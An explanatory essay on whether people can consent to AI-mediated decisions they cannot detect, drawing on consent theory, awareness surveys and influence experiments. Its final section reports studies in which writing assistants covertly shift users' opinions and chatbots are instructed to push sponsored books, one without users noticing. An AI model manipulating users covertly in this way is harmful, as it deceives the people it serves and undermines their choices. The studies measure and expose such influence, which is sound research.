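# Can the public meaningfully consent to AI-mediated decisions it cannot detect?

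## What is an undetectable AI-mediated decision, and what would consenting to one involve?

An AI-mediated decision is one that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes, recommends or shapes. Banks use such systems to judge who is likely to repay a loan, employers to sort job applications, welfare agencies to check claims, and hospitals to pick out the scans a doctor should read first. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from large numbers of past cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The same family of techniques ranks social media feeds, recommends products in online shops and generates the suggestions that appear as people type.

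An AI-mediated decision is undetectable when the person it affects has no way to tell that an AI system played a part in it. For example, a letter refusing a loan reads the same whether a clerk or a program assessed the application. People ordinarily use consent to explain why a surgeon may operate or a neighbour may borrow the car, but it is hard to see how anyone can consent to something they don't know about. How serious this difficulty is depends on what exactly the person doesn't know and what consent requires.

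### Decisions about people, and influence on what people decide

In the 2019 conference paper *Invisible Influence*, Susser observes that scholars had long worried about AI tools that make decisions about people, but had only recently turned to tools that influence the decisions people make for themselves. These two kinds of tools raise different problems for consent.

In the familiar case, an organisation makes a decision about a person. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define an automated decision system as one that wholly or partly automates decisions about people, and they call the person being decided about the decision subject. Their examples include university admissions, pretrial detention, staff screening and immigration. Several parties may hold power over the same decision subject. When American courts began to consult COMPAS, a program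 that estimates the risk a defendant poses, its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. A defendant who wanted to give or refuse consent would have had to deal with a company as well as a judge.

Influence on a person's own decisions works through the setting in which she makes them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this setting a choice architecture. In their stock example, a cafeteria, people tend to take whatever food sits at eye level. Susser asks what would follow if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each customer. Websites and apps do roughly this, using what they have recorded about each visitor. When the fitness app Garmin Connect detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a list of healthy work habits that included an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Uber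 used to show its drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact premium they would earn in each area. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours, so drivers who had learned to follow the map went on following it without knowing what premium they would earn.

Nobody in these examples receives a refusal letter, and the user who clicks or the driver who follows a route feels that the choice is their own. Susser adds that they rarely notice the technology because people who are used to a tool attend to what they are doing with it, as a carpenter watches the nail and forgets the hammer. A hidden influence is an unnoticed effect on what a person sees, believes or chooses. Some cases are both hidden influences and decisions about a person. A shop that sets a price for one particular customer makes a decision about her and also changes the terms on which she decides whether to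 buy.

### Four things that can be hidden

A person may not know that a kind of system exists, that it was used in her own case, how it works, or what difference it made. Stone and Mittelstadt call the first two operational opacity, meaning that people cannot tell when or where an organisation is using a system. They call the third technical opacity, meaning that people know about the system but cannot follow how it reaches its output. Neither term covers the difference a system made, which can be unclear even to someone who understands the system well.

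Suppose that a woman called Joan, a bookkeeper in her late fifties, meets all four in one week.

Joan's washing machine breaks and she orders another online. The shop's software has estimated from her browsing that she is in a hurry, so it shows her a price £30 higher than her neighbour would see. Joan has never heard of shops doing this. To agree or refuse, she would need to know that the price varies between customers and that software sets hers using information about her. She could then compare prices on another device, shop elsewhere, or decide that saving £30 is not worth the trouble.

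A woman applying for a job has read that some employers use AI to screen applicants, but she doesn't know whether this employer does. To consent, she would need to know before sending her CV whether AI will screen applicants for this vacancy.

Real applicants are in the same position. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) reports a plaintiff's allegation that recruitment software from Workday blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim against the company. To belong to the group, an applicant must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday replied in November 2026 that there is no evidence of this for the great majority, since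 each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also said that the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These are a defendant's arguments, which the court will hear in March 2027. If Workday is right about the outcomes, someone in Joan's place could not have told from them whether AI was involved.

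On Thursday Joan has a chest X-ray. A poster in the waiting room says that software helps to rank scans by urgency, so she knows that the system exists and that the hospital is using it on her, but not how it works. She does not need to know the program's internal arithmetic, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that people could understand it anyway, since a complex model may combine millions of interdependent features. They would have an organisation explain the data behind the model, how it uses the model in its work, and the likely consequences for the person the decision affects. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes a shorter list for patients. Health workers would explain that a computer system analysed the data, that it relies on patterns learned from data and not on a clinician's judgement of the individual, and that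 the patient may ask for a human review. Joan would probably also want to know how often the software gives an urgent scan low priority.

Some parts of AI-mediated decisions are obscure because somebody prefers to keep them that way. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates opacity that comes from complexity from opacity that comes from trade secrecy, and *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which a party in power could find a justification if it wanted to. The distinction matters for consent because an organisation can end secrecy by publishing, whereas complexity may remain despite the best efforts at explanation. Both kinds of opacity can also occur together. When Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two AI recruitment platforms in 2026, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, and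 the platforms offered little or no account of how they had turned a CV into a number, so even a candidate who knew her score would have known very little about how it was reached.

Joan writes to the council about its plan to close a bus route, and a writing assistant finishes some of her sentences. She chose the tool, can see when it is working, and roughly understands how. The letter comes out milder than the one she had in mind. She can't tell whether the suggestions softened it or she calmed down, because she can't compare it with the letter she would have written alone. The company that makes the assistant might know, from comparing thousands of users, that its suggestions tend to soften complaints. Joan could learn this before she starts writing, and since consent comes before the act, that is probably what she needs to know to consent.

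### What consent does

Philosophers treat consent as an act with a moral effect. *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (Healey, 2018) quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who writes that consent can "make an action right when it would otherwise have been wrong". For example, a stranger who cuts Joan's hair while she dozes on a train wrongs her, but a trainee hairdresser who has her permission does not.

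Healey thinks Hurd's formula is slightly too strong. If the owner of a great painting consents to someone burning it, the burning no longer wrongs the owner, but it may still be wrong. On Healey's account, consent cancels a duty that one person owes another and leaves other duties in place. A patient who agrees to either of two operations releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut, but the surgeon must still choose the operation that seems better for the patient. Similarly, even if Joan agreed to have her X-ray sorted, that would not excuse the hospital for buying bad software.

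Two features of consent bear directly on hidden systems. First, missing permission matters even when the person never finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the case of a surgeon who takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to carry out an experimental procedure, which is a gross violation even though the patient notices nothing. Second, people consent to an action under a description. If Joan agreed to "having a doctor look at my X-ray", she did not obviously agree to having a program decide when the doctor will look.

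Consent is easily confused with awareness, notice and acceptance. Awareness is knowing that an AI system is involved, and Joan was aware of AI screening on Tuesday without having agreed to anything. Notice is something an organisation gives. The hospital gave notice by putting up its poster, and would have done so even if Joan had not seen it. Acceptance is an attitude. Joan might not mind the software, but the hospital can hardly claim her permission on the basis of a feeling she never expressed. People disagree about whether silence can sometimes express acceptance.

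Mere use of a service is the weakest substitute for consent. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (2026), a study of app reviews, found that only a small share of reviews mentioned AI, although AI features were widespread in the apps. Reviewers may know about a feature and not mention it, so this is limited evidence that users were unaware of the AI. The study also found that apps with AI had lower satisfaction overall, but that the relation reversed once the analysis controlled for explicit mentions of AI. This suggests that the dissatisfied users are mostly those who notice the AI. If so, a company cannot treat the other users' satisfaction as approval of its AI, because they have formed no view of it.

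### One person's consent and a public's

The consent described so far concerns what others may do to one person. Public consent is different, and political philosophers have never fully settled what it means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it, but that people who have joined a political community must accept the decisions of its majority. David Hume objected that almost all actual states began in violence, without asking the governed. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that the consent people give by merely staying put was not enough, and that citizens had to take an active part in justifying the laws.

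Suppose that parliament, after a proper debate, passed a law allowing shops to set personal prices, and that Joan had voted for the party that opposed it. In one sense the public would have consented, but Joan would not have. A person who consents can also refuse for herself, whereas a public decision binds even the people who lost the vote. Voters would need to know that shops set personal prices and how this affects customers in general, but not what happened to Joan on Monday. Not knowing about her own case prevents Joan from consenting, but it need not stop the public from deciding about the practice. If people didn't know the practice existed, neither would be possible.

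Consent matters in these debates largely because it is one route to legitimacy, an organisation's moral entitlement to hold the power it uses. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that the organisation has that entitlement, and the belief can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt give Volkswagen as one example. It kept its reputation as an upstanding company until 2015 because the public did not know that it had fitted diesel cars with software that lowered their emissions during official tests. Abiri deliberately uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful, arguing that a system can perform well and still provoke revolt if people do not recognise its authority. That is a good reason to study the belief, but for undetectable decisions the belief is a poor guide to the entitlement, since people will not object to a system they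 do not know exists.

### The argument

The problem can now take the form of an argument.

1. A person consents to an AI-mediated decision only if she knows about it.
2. Many AI-mediated decisions are unknown to the people they affect.
3. Therefore those people have not consented to those decisions.

The conclusion follows, provided that "know" means the same thing in both premises. If it means knowing that a system exists and is in use, premise 1 is very hard to deny, and Stone and Mittelstadt treat it as true by definition that a person "cannot consent to something of which they are unaware". But premise 2 then covers only cases like Joan's washing machine and her job application. If knowing also requires understanding how the system works and what difference it makes, premise 2 becomes true of nearly every case, including the X-ray and the letter, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, because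 patients consent every day to drugs whose workings they could not explain.

Premise 2 is a factual claim that depends on how many people know when AI is involved and whether they notice its influence at the time. It could become false if the law made organisations tell people, if notices and labels worked, or if auditors, regulators and the press found out on the public's behalf. Premise 1 depends on what informed consent requires in medicine and research, whether a doctor must tell a patient that AI helped to decide, and whether ignorance destroys consent or only weakens it. Even if both premises hold, it does not follow that the organisations have acted wrongly. That would require a further premise, that only the consent of the people affected can entitle anyone to make such decisions. We can test that premise by asking what else could make a hidden decision legitimate.

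## How many people know when AI is involved, and who are they?

The argument about consent assumes that people are often unaware of AI-mediated decisions that affect them. Pollsters have tested this assumption in several countries, and between 16% and 97% of people count as aware, depending on the question. Almost everyone in Britain has heard of AI, and about a quarter have heard that it helps to assess loans. Nearly half of American adults cannot say whether a doctor has ever used it in their care.

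### Patients and doctors

The fullest recent figures come from American medicine. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from its standing panel between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. It asked them whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctor or other healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care. Sixteen per cent said yes, 37% said no and 46% said they were not sure.

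Pew then asked the 607 people who had said yes how well they understood what their providers had done with AI. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 22% said they understood extremely or very well, 44% somewhat well, and 32% not too well or not at all. Since 16% of adults had said yes, about 3.5% of American adults both know that a provider has used AI on them and think they understand well how it was used.

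The people who answered no are harder to classify, because some of them are probably mistaken. Many doctors report using AI. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February, giving them a list of 17 uses of AI and asking which they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one, up from 38% in 2023, although the Association has lengthened the list since then. The Association's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), said that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, but that figure includes another 9% who were uncertain which tools their practice offered. The survey report describes the 81% as "any awareness or use".

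Subtracting Pew's 16% from one of these numbers does not show that doctors have used AI on more than half of Americans without their knowing. One reason is that the Association counted doctors, while Pew counted patients. If 72% of doctors use AI, but each uses it for only 5% of their patients, AI has been used for 3.6% of patients. If the same 72% use it for every patient, and each patient has seen three doctors picked at random, the chance that none of the three used AI is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 2%, so AI has been used for about 98% of patients. The Association's survey is compatible with both scenarios.

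Doctors and patients may also disagree about what counts as AI use. The most common use on the Association's list was summarising medical research and standards of care, reported by 39% of doctors, while only 17% reported using AI to assist diagnosis. In *Disclosure Without Control*, the physician Ashoo (2026) describes a doctor who asks an AI search tool about current treatment recommendations, enters nothing about the patient, and treats the patient accordingly. This doctor would tick a box on the Association's list, but a patient who watched the whole thing might reasonably tell Pew that AI had played no part in her care.

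Hospitals also run software that no individual doctor chose. Ashoo cites a federal figure that 71% of American hospitals in 2024 used predictive AI within their electronic health records, such as systems that flag patients at risk of sepsis or readmission. Doctors' own reports may miss this, and the Association did not check what their organisations had installed. Ashoo concludes that nobody can correlate the three figures directly but that the gap between them is a signal, which seems about right. Pew's 16% probably underestimates the share of patients whose care has involved AI, but no one knows by how much. To find out, researchers would have to match patients' answers to records of the software that their clinics ran.

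### Loans, benefits and police cameras

Outside medicine, the best evidence on particular uses is British. For *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. NatCen, which ran the fieldwork, explains in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that it used a panel it recruits by random selection, and that 62% of those invited took part. Respondents read a definition of AI and then said whether they had heard of each of eight uses.

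Ninety-three per cent of respondents had heard of driverless cars, and 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing. Sixty-one per cent had heard of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Far fewer had heard of mental health chatbots (25%), robots that do physical tasks in care homes (24%), software that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan (24%), or software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits (18%).

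People had heard of what the newspapers write about. Driverless cars were not yet part of daily life in Britain, but respondents were almost four times as likely to know of them as of software that might have judged their own mortgage application. The Institute found much the same in its previous survey, in 2022/23, so awareness of these assessment tools does not seem to have grown much while public services were adopting them. (The two surveys questioned different people, so this is a rough comparison.)

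The Institute did not ask respondents whether a lender or welfare office had used AI on them, because it expected that they would find this difficult to say. But people can know that a lender used AI on their application only if they know that lenders use AI at all. So if the self-reports are accurate, at most 24% of UK residents could have known that AI was used on their own loan application, and the true share is presumably much smaller.

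People can be aware of AI in general without knowing when it is involved. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were at least aware of AI. Joan, the bookkeeper in the earlier examples, had heard of AI long before she bought the washing machine, but that did not help her to suspect the price.

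### Social media feeds

On social media, an AI system picks and orders the posts each user sees. Pollsters usually call it "the algorithm" in their questions, and some people who recognise that word may not think of it as AI.

Several recent surveys cover feeds. The Nebraska Rural Poll's *Algorithms* (2025) reports 943 replies to a questionnaire posted to 6,745 rural households in June and July 2025. *Growing up* (2025), from the group of consumer organisations Euroconsumers, reports a July 2025 survey of 3,351 teenagers aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. *Forced Feed* (2026), from the campaigning foundation Cybersmile, reports an October 2025 poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the UK. The most recent, Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026), covers 1,000 American adults in May 2026. For comparison, Meyer's *As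 Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (2018) reports a Pew survey of American Facebook users from May and June 2018.

| Survey | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska Rural Poll | How aware respondents are that algorithms tailor certain online content to them | 67% very or completely aware |
| Euroconsumers | "On social media, I don't notice algorithms shaping my feed" | 42% agree, 32% neutral, 26% disagree |
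| Cybersmile | How far respondents understand how algorithms work on social media | 40% do not understand |
| Verasight | "How often do you see AI on social media?" | 80% at least sometimes |
| Pew in 2018, in Meyer | How well users understand why certain posts appear in their news feed | 53% not well |

The survey questions in this table differ too much to establish whether two thirds of people know about the algorithm or four in ten do not. The Nebraska researchers asked about awareness, Cybersmile and Pew about understanding, and Euroconsumers about noticing. Verasight's question is ambiguous, since a respondent who "sees AI" on social media may be thinking of a fake photograph of a flood and not of the system that showed it to her.

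Many of the teenagers surveyed evidently know that something selects the posts in their social media feeds, although Euroconsumers takes the 42% as a sign that they have little awareness of algorithms. Of the same teenagers, 56% said they worry that social media influences them by controlling their feed, 57% said that algorithms make them spend more time on social media than they want, and 68% wanted more control over what appears there. A teenager can know about this influence and still not notice it while scrolling, and experiments test whether people notice it better than surveys do.

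The 53% from 2018 and the 40% from 2025 don't show that understanding has improved, because the first figure covers Facebook users in America and the second covers everyone over 16 in Britain. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024), a review of 169 studies published up to 2023, found that researchers generally believe awareness has risen, helped by news coverage, but that studies following the same people over time are lacking.

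### How the question changes the answer

Most researchers ask people to judge their own knowledge. In their review, Gagrčin and colleagues counted 102 studies that recorded people's own understanding of algorithms and only 15 that checked it against facts. Checking is hard because companies keep their ranking systems secret and change them often, so even researchers don't fully know how they work. The 15 studies mostly test undisputed points, such as whether people wrongly believe that algorithms are unbiased or that Facebook's feed is not personalised.

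People's own reports of their knowledge and use of AI can be too high or too low. In DSIT's survey, 84% of those aged 16 to 19 said they had known a lot or a fair amount about AI beforehand, but psychologists have long found that people overestimate how well they understand complicated things. Pew's 16% may likewise include a few patients who mistook ordinary dictation software for AI. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute suspects that its 40% figure for the use of large language models is too low, because search engines had begun to include them and some people were using them without realising.

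Surveys can also tell people about AI just before asking whether they know about it. The Nebraska questionnaire explained that algorithms use data about media users to personalise what they see online, then asked respondents to rate how aware they were of this. Only 14% chose "not at all aware", an answer that people who had just read the explanation might have avoided. The Ada Lovelace Institute also told its respondents in advance that each of the eight technologies uses AI to some degree, but it then asked whether they had heard of each one, which is a plainer question and probably harder to fudge.

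Whether "not sure" appears in survey results depends largely on whether the pollster offers it as an answer. Pew offered it on the question about doctors, and 46% chose it. The Association did not offer doctors an equivalent option in 2023. When it did, 18% chose it in 2024 and 9% in 2026. In 2023, doctors who were unsure had to name a tool or say they had none, so the survey could not identify those who did not know what software their own practice ran and could therefore hardly tell a patient.

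A patient who says "not sure" might never have thought about it, or might know that hospitals use AI but not whether hers did. She might remember the doctor's phone on the desk during the appointment and wonder whether it was taking notes. For most patients, "not sure" is the best-informed answer available, because they have no way to rule AI out. "No" is more likely to be wrong, although Pew's wording, "to the best of your knowledge", allows it to mean "not that anyone told me". The 37% who said "no" therefore shouldn't be counted as better informed than the 46% who said "not sure". Consent depends on whether a patient knows that AI played a part in her own care, and one who wrongly says no is further from the truth than one who admits she cannot tell.

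Finally, survey respondents don't fully represent the people whose awareness is in doubt. Only 14% of the households that received the Nebraska questionnaire returned it, and the researchers advise caution in generalising from it. DSIT estimates that 21% of the adults it approached responded. The Ada Lovelace Institute recruited extra people with low incomes and low digital skills, but still thinks the least digitally skilled are under-represented. Those people are also the least likely to have read about AI, so the published awareness figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

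### Who is more likely to know

Education is the most consistent predictor of awareness. In Nebraska, 75% of people with at least a four-year degree were very or completely aware that algorithms recommend content to them, compared with 34% of those with a high school diploma or less. In Pew's survey, 25% of people with a postgraduate degree said a provider had used AI in their care, compared with 11% of those with a high school diploma or less.

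But the share of people who were not sure was nearly the same, at 48% of postgraduates and 46% of people with a high school education or less. That leaves roughly 27% of postgraduates and 43% of the less educated group answering no. Pew's data don't show why more educated people were more likely to say yes. They may go to hospitals that use more AI, get more explanation from their doctors, or guess yes more readily because they have read that such tools are common.

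Younger people are much more aware of feed algorithms than older people. Among rural Nebraskans aged 19 to 29, 86% were very or completely aware that algorithms recommend content to them, compared with 31% of those aged 65 and over. DSIT found a similar age difference for AI in general. In its survey, 84% of older teenagers said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, compared with 48% of people aged 55 to 64 and 9% of those aged 85 or over.

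Men tend to report more awareness of algorithms than women, according to studies reviewed by Gagrčin and colleagues, including a 2021 Norwegian survey by Gran and colleagues. The difference may partly reflect confidence, since self-ratings measure how much people think they know, but the review also cites work in which men, younger people and the better educated were less likely to hold misconceptions about algorithms. The review links internet skills mainly to behavior rather than awareness. People who know how to judge content or manage their privacy are better at adapting their use of a platform to its algorithm.

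Studies conflict on whether frequent use helps people understand algorithms. A good deal of research suggests that people learn about algorithms by using them, and learn more by using several platforms, but a 2022 Swiss study by Festic found that frequent use does not guarantee understanding. People tend to notice algorithms when something goes wrong, for example when a recommendation is so far off that they feel misunderstood. Others realize that their news feeds are selective when they compare them with friends' feeds and discover what is missing from their own. The review cites several studies for this finding, including Rader and Gray (2015).

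In *When knowing more means doing less*, Chung (2025) found that heavier social media users knew less about the algorithms behind their feeds. Chung surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 in May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey measured social media use and knowledge of algorithms on five-point scales, and each extra point of use went with a knowledge score about 0.23 lower. Chung suggests that people who grew up with feeds take them for granted, and that familiarity gives them a feeling of understanding that stops them from asking questions. Chung's earlier work with Wihbey had found that heavier users knew more.

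The age of the sample may account for some of the disagreement. In a survey of all adults, people who hardly use social media are often old and have had little chance to learn about it, so knowledge rises with use. Nearly everyone under 26 has had that chance, and the lightest users in that group may include those who cut down because of what they had learned. The narrow sample could also explain why Chung found no effect of age, gender or education, since the respondents differed by at most seven years in age and 99.7% of them had finished high school.

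Political orientation was the other significant predictor in Chung's survey, with conservatives scoring lower. Each step toward the liberal end of a seven-point scale went with a score 0.059 higher, a difference of about 0.35, or roughly half a standard deviation, between very conservative and very liberal respondents. The score covers ethical considerations and the motives behind algorithms as well as how they work, so it may partly reflect how critical respondents were of technology companies. A single sample of paid volunteers is also weak evidence for a political divide.

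People may know so little about AI's role in loan and benefit decisions because they see few outcomes and have little to compare them with. A feed shows its user thousands of outcomes, some of them odd, and she can compare it with her friends' feeds. Platform workers, whose income depends on an algorithm, even experiment on it to find out what it rewards. A mortgage applicant has just as much at stake, but she gets only one letter, and few people share theirs.

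### Knowing more and doing less

Consent takes more than knowledge, because a person must also act on what they know, if only by saying yes or no. Chung's main finding is discouraging here. The young adults who knew more about algorithms trusted social media content less, but were also less likely to say they would correct misinformation by warning others in a comment, sharing contrary information or reporting a post to the platform. In a statistical model that estimated several relations at once, greater knowledge was also associated with less interest in seeking out opposing views.

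The result for correcting misinformation is stronger than the one for opposing views. Knowledge correlated with the intention to correct misinformation at −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people, and the link held in a separate regression. For opposing views, the simple correlation was −0.08, which Chung could not distinguish from zero. That link appears only in the larger model, where it runs through the belief that social media offers little variety anyway. Chung calls all of this exploratory and correlational.

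Chung's explanation is "algorithmic cynicism". People who understand how much a platform controls may conclude that their own efforts make no difference, much as people who worry about privacy often do nothing to protect it. Chung did not measure cynicism, and other explanations also fit the data. People who know that platforms promote posts that attract comments have a good reason not to comment on a false one. Heavy users knew less and have more occasions to correct people, so amount of use may explain part of the raw correlation. Causation may also run the other way, if people argued with strangers online, gave up, and learned from the experience how feeds work.

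Other evidence is mixed. In Nebraska only 19% agreed that they often consciously train recommendation systems to match their preferences, although 67% knew very well that the systems tailor content to them. But half of Cybersmile's respondents said they had acted to change their feed after seeing something harmful or unwanted. Gagrčin and colleagues describe an eleven-session after-school programme in which students investigated and experimented with the platforms they used, and became better at understanding and dealing with them. The project was small and used volunteers, but it suggests that learning by doing may not produce the helplessness that Chung suspects.

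If Chung is even partly right, organisations should be slow to treat inaction as agreement. A user who knows about the algorithm and leaves her settings alone may be content with it, or she may have decided that changing them is pointless, which would not amount to permission.

### How much people want to be told

In Pew's survey, 72% of American adults said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them if it is using AI in their care, while 7% said it was not too important or not at all important. Majorities in every age, gender, education and ethnic group considered it extremely or very important.

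Pew also asked half of its sample about particular tasks, which helps because people readily endorse openness in surveys. Eighty-one per cent thought a provider should tell them if AI is analysing their scans, and the same share if it is making a diagnosis. Eighty per cent wanted to know if it is explaining lab results, 72% if it is taking notes, 64% if it is ordering repeat prescriptions and 56% if it is scheduling an appointment, which many hospitals would never think to mention. A third said they did not need to know about scheduling. Fewer people wanted to be told about tasks further from medical decisions, which suggests that most respondents thought about the question rather than simply agreeing.

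The American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability ranked first, new requirements for patient consent sixth, and new requirements to disclose AI use to patients last. Doctors may still support telling patients, since the question was about their own confidence in the tools, but pressure from doctors is unlikely to make disclosure more common.

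Pew also asked Americans about having a say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, which is a stronger demand than being told about it. It found that 53% thought they had little or no say, 63% would like more, and only 21% were comfortable with the amount they had. White adults were the most likely to feel they had little or no say, at 60%, compared with 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. They were also more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know when AI helps with a diagnosis, a scan or a lab result. The researchers do not explain the difference, but it makes it unsafe to assume that the groups with the most reason to distrust a system will be the ones who ask about it.

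People in Britain express the same wish. In Cybersmile's survey, 69% of respondents said they would like more insight into how the algorithm decides what they see. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 61% said they would be more comfortable with AI if they had information on how an AI system had made a decision about them, and 65% said they would be more comfortable if there were a procedure for appealing against such decisions. In DSIT's survey, 78% agreed that the government needs to legislate to improve transparency about how companies develop AI systems.

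### What unequal awareness does to individual consent

Many consent schemes require people to act first, either by opting out or by asking the organisation questions. These schemes can only record the wishes of people who already know there is something to refuse.

Suppose a hospital lets patients refuse AI analysis of their scans but does not bring it up, and half of patients at every education level would refuse if they knew. Take Pew's figures as a rough guide to who knows. Of every hundred patients with a postgraduate degree, 25 would know and 12 or 13 would refuse. Of every hundred with a high school education or less, 11 would know and five or six would refuse. The hospital's records would wrongly suggest that the great majority of patients accept the software and that less educated patients mind it least, when half of each group objects. Among patients who object, those with a postgraduate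 degree would be more than twice as likely to refuse as those with a high school education or less.

A public information campaign would narrow some of this gap. It could tell people that lenders and welfare offices use AI, and if it worked, the 24% and 18% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey would rise. But it could not tell a patient whether AI had read her own scan, which she will know only if someone at the hospital tells her. Nearly the same share of patients were unsure at every level of education, which suggests that this uncertainty has little to do with general knowledge. Individual consent therefore requires the organisation to tell each person when AI is involved in their case, without waiting to be asked.

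People probably most need to be told about AI where awareness of it is lowest. Of the eight uses in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, people were least likely to have heard of software that assesses claims for benefits such as Universal Credit, the UK's main payment for people on low incomes. DSIT's figures show a similar pattern, though they measure use rather than awareness. Seventy-five per cent of people with a degree had used generative AI, which produces text or images, in the previous three months, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications. A claimant with few qualifications is therefore less likely than most people to have encountered the technology, and the office that uses it on her claim may be the only place where she could find out about it.

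## Do people notice an AI's influence while it is working on them?

Surveys are a poor way to measure how often people miss an AI's influence, because someone who missed it has nothing to report. Researchers therefore create the influence themselves, giving some people an AI tool that leans in one direction and others a neutral tool or none. They compare the groups' opinions or choices, then ask the people who used a tool whether it seemed slanted.

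### Writing assistants that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, much as email programs do. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the language model behind the editor to argue in favour of social media for half of these participants and against it for the other half.

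People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction. Both shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

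Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant agreed with a participant's own view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. When it contradicted the participant's view, 30% disagreed, but more than half still called it balanced. About 20% of that group thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. These questions measure noticing indirectly, since a person might see that the suggestions lean one way and still find them reasonable. The researchers also deliberately made the assistant strongly one-sided and measured opinions only minutes later.

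Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the shift in writers' opinions. The first was that the writers had merely learned some new arguments. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with a biased assistant, some after reading a list of the assistant's arguments, and some with neither. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with the unaided group, more than the list did. The second explanation was that writers accepted suggestions out of laziness and then stood by the resulting text. But about 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too.

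Weeks before the writing task, a second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, and the control group did not move. Most people with the biased assistant called it reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

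Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggest why. Nineteen people wrote with a similar assistant, then watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. When a suggestion appeared, they stopped planning their own sentence to judge it. Most accepted suggestions that they broadly agreed with or that did not contradict what they meant to say. They felt in control throughout because they could always delete a suggestion. One participant had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

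A writer who checks whether she agrees with each suggestion would catch a false one, but not a slanted selection of true ones. She may believe every sentence about loneliness or fake news and still end up with a more negative post than she had in mind. Joan's letter to the council could have become milder in this way, through a series of polite phrases she had no objection to. A few of the 19 did notice. One remarked on how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them, and another typed quickly so that none would appear.

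### Chatbots that sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured both influence and detection in a shopping experiment. In it, 2,012 Americans who read eBooks browsed a catalogue of real titles and chose one to receive. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers unaffected by the sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

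Some readers used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. One version of the chatbot simply displayed sponsored books first. The researchers instructed the other versions to persuade readers to choose sponsored books. One of these had to do so without letting readers notice, and another came with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted title. Afterwards, the researchers asked readers whether the system had seemed biased and which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a reader named that were sponsored, or zero if the reader noticed no bias.

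| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

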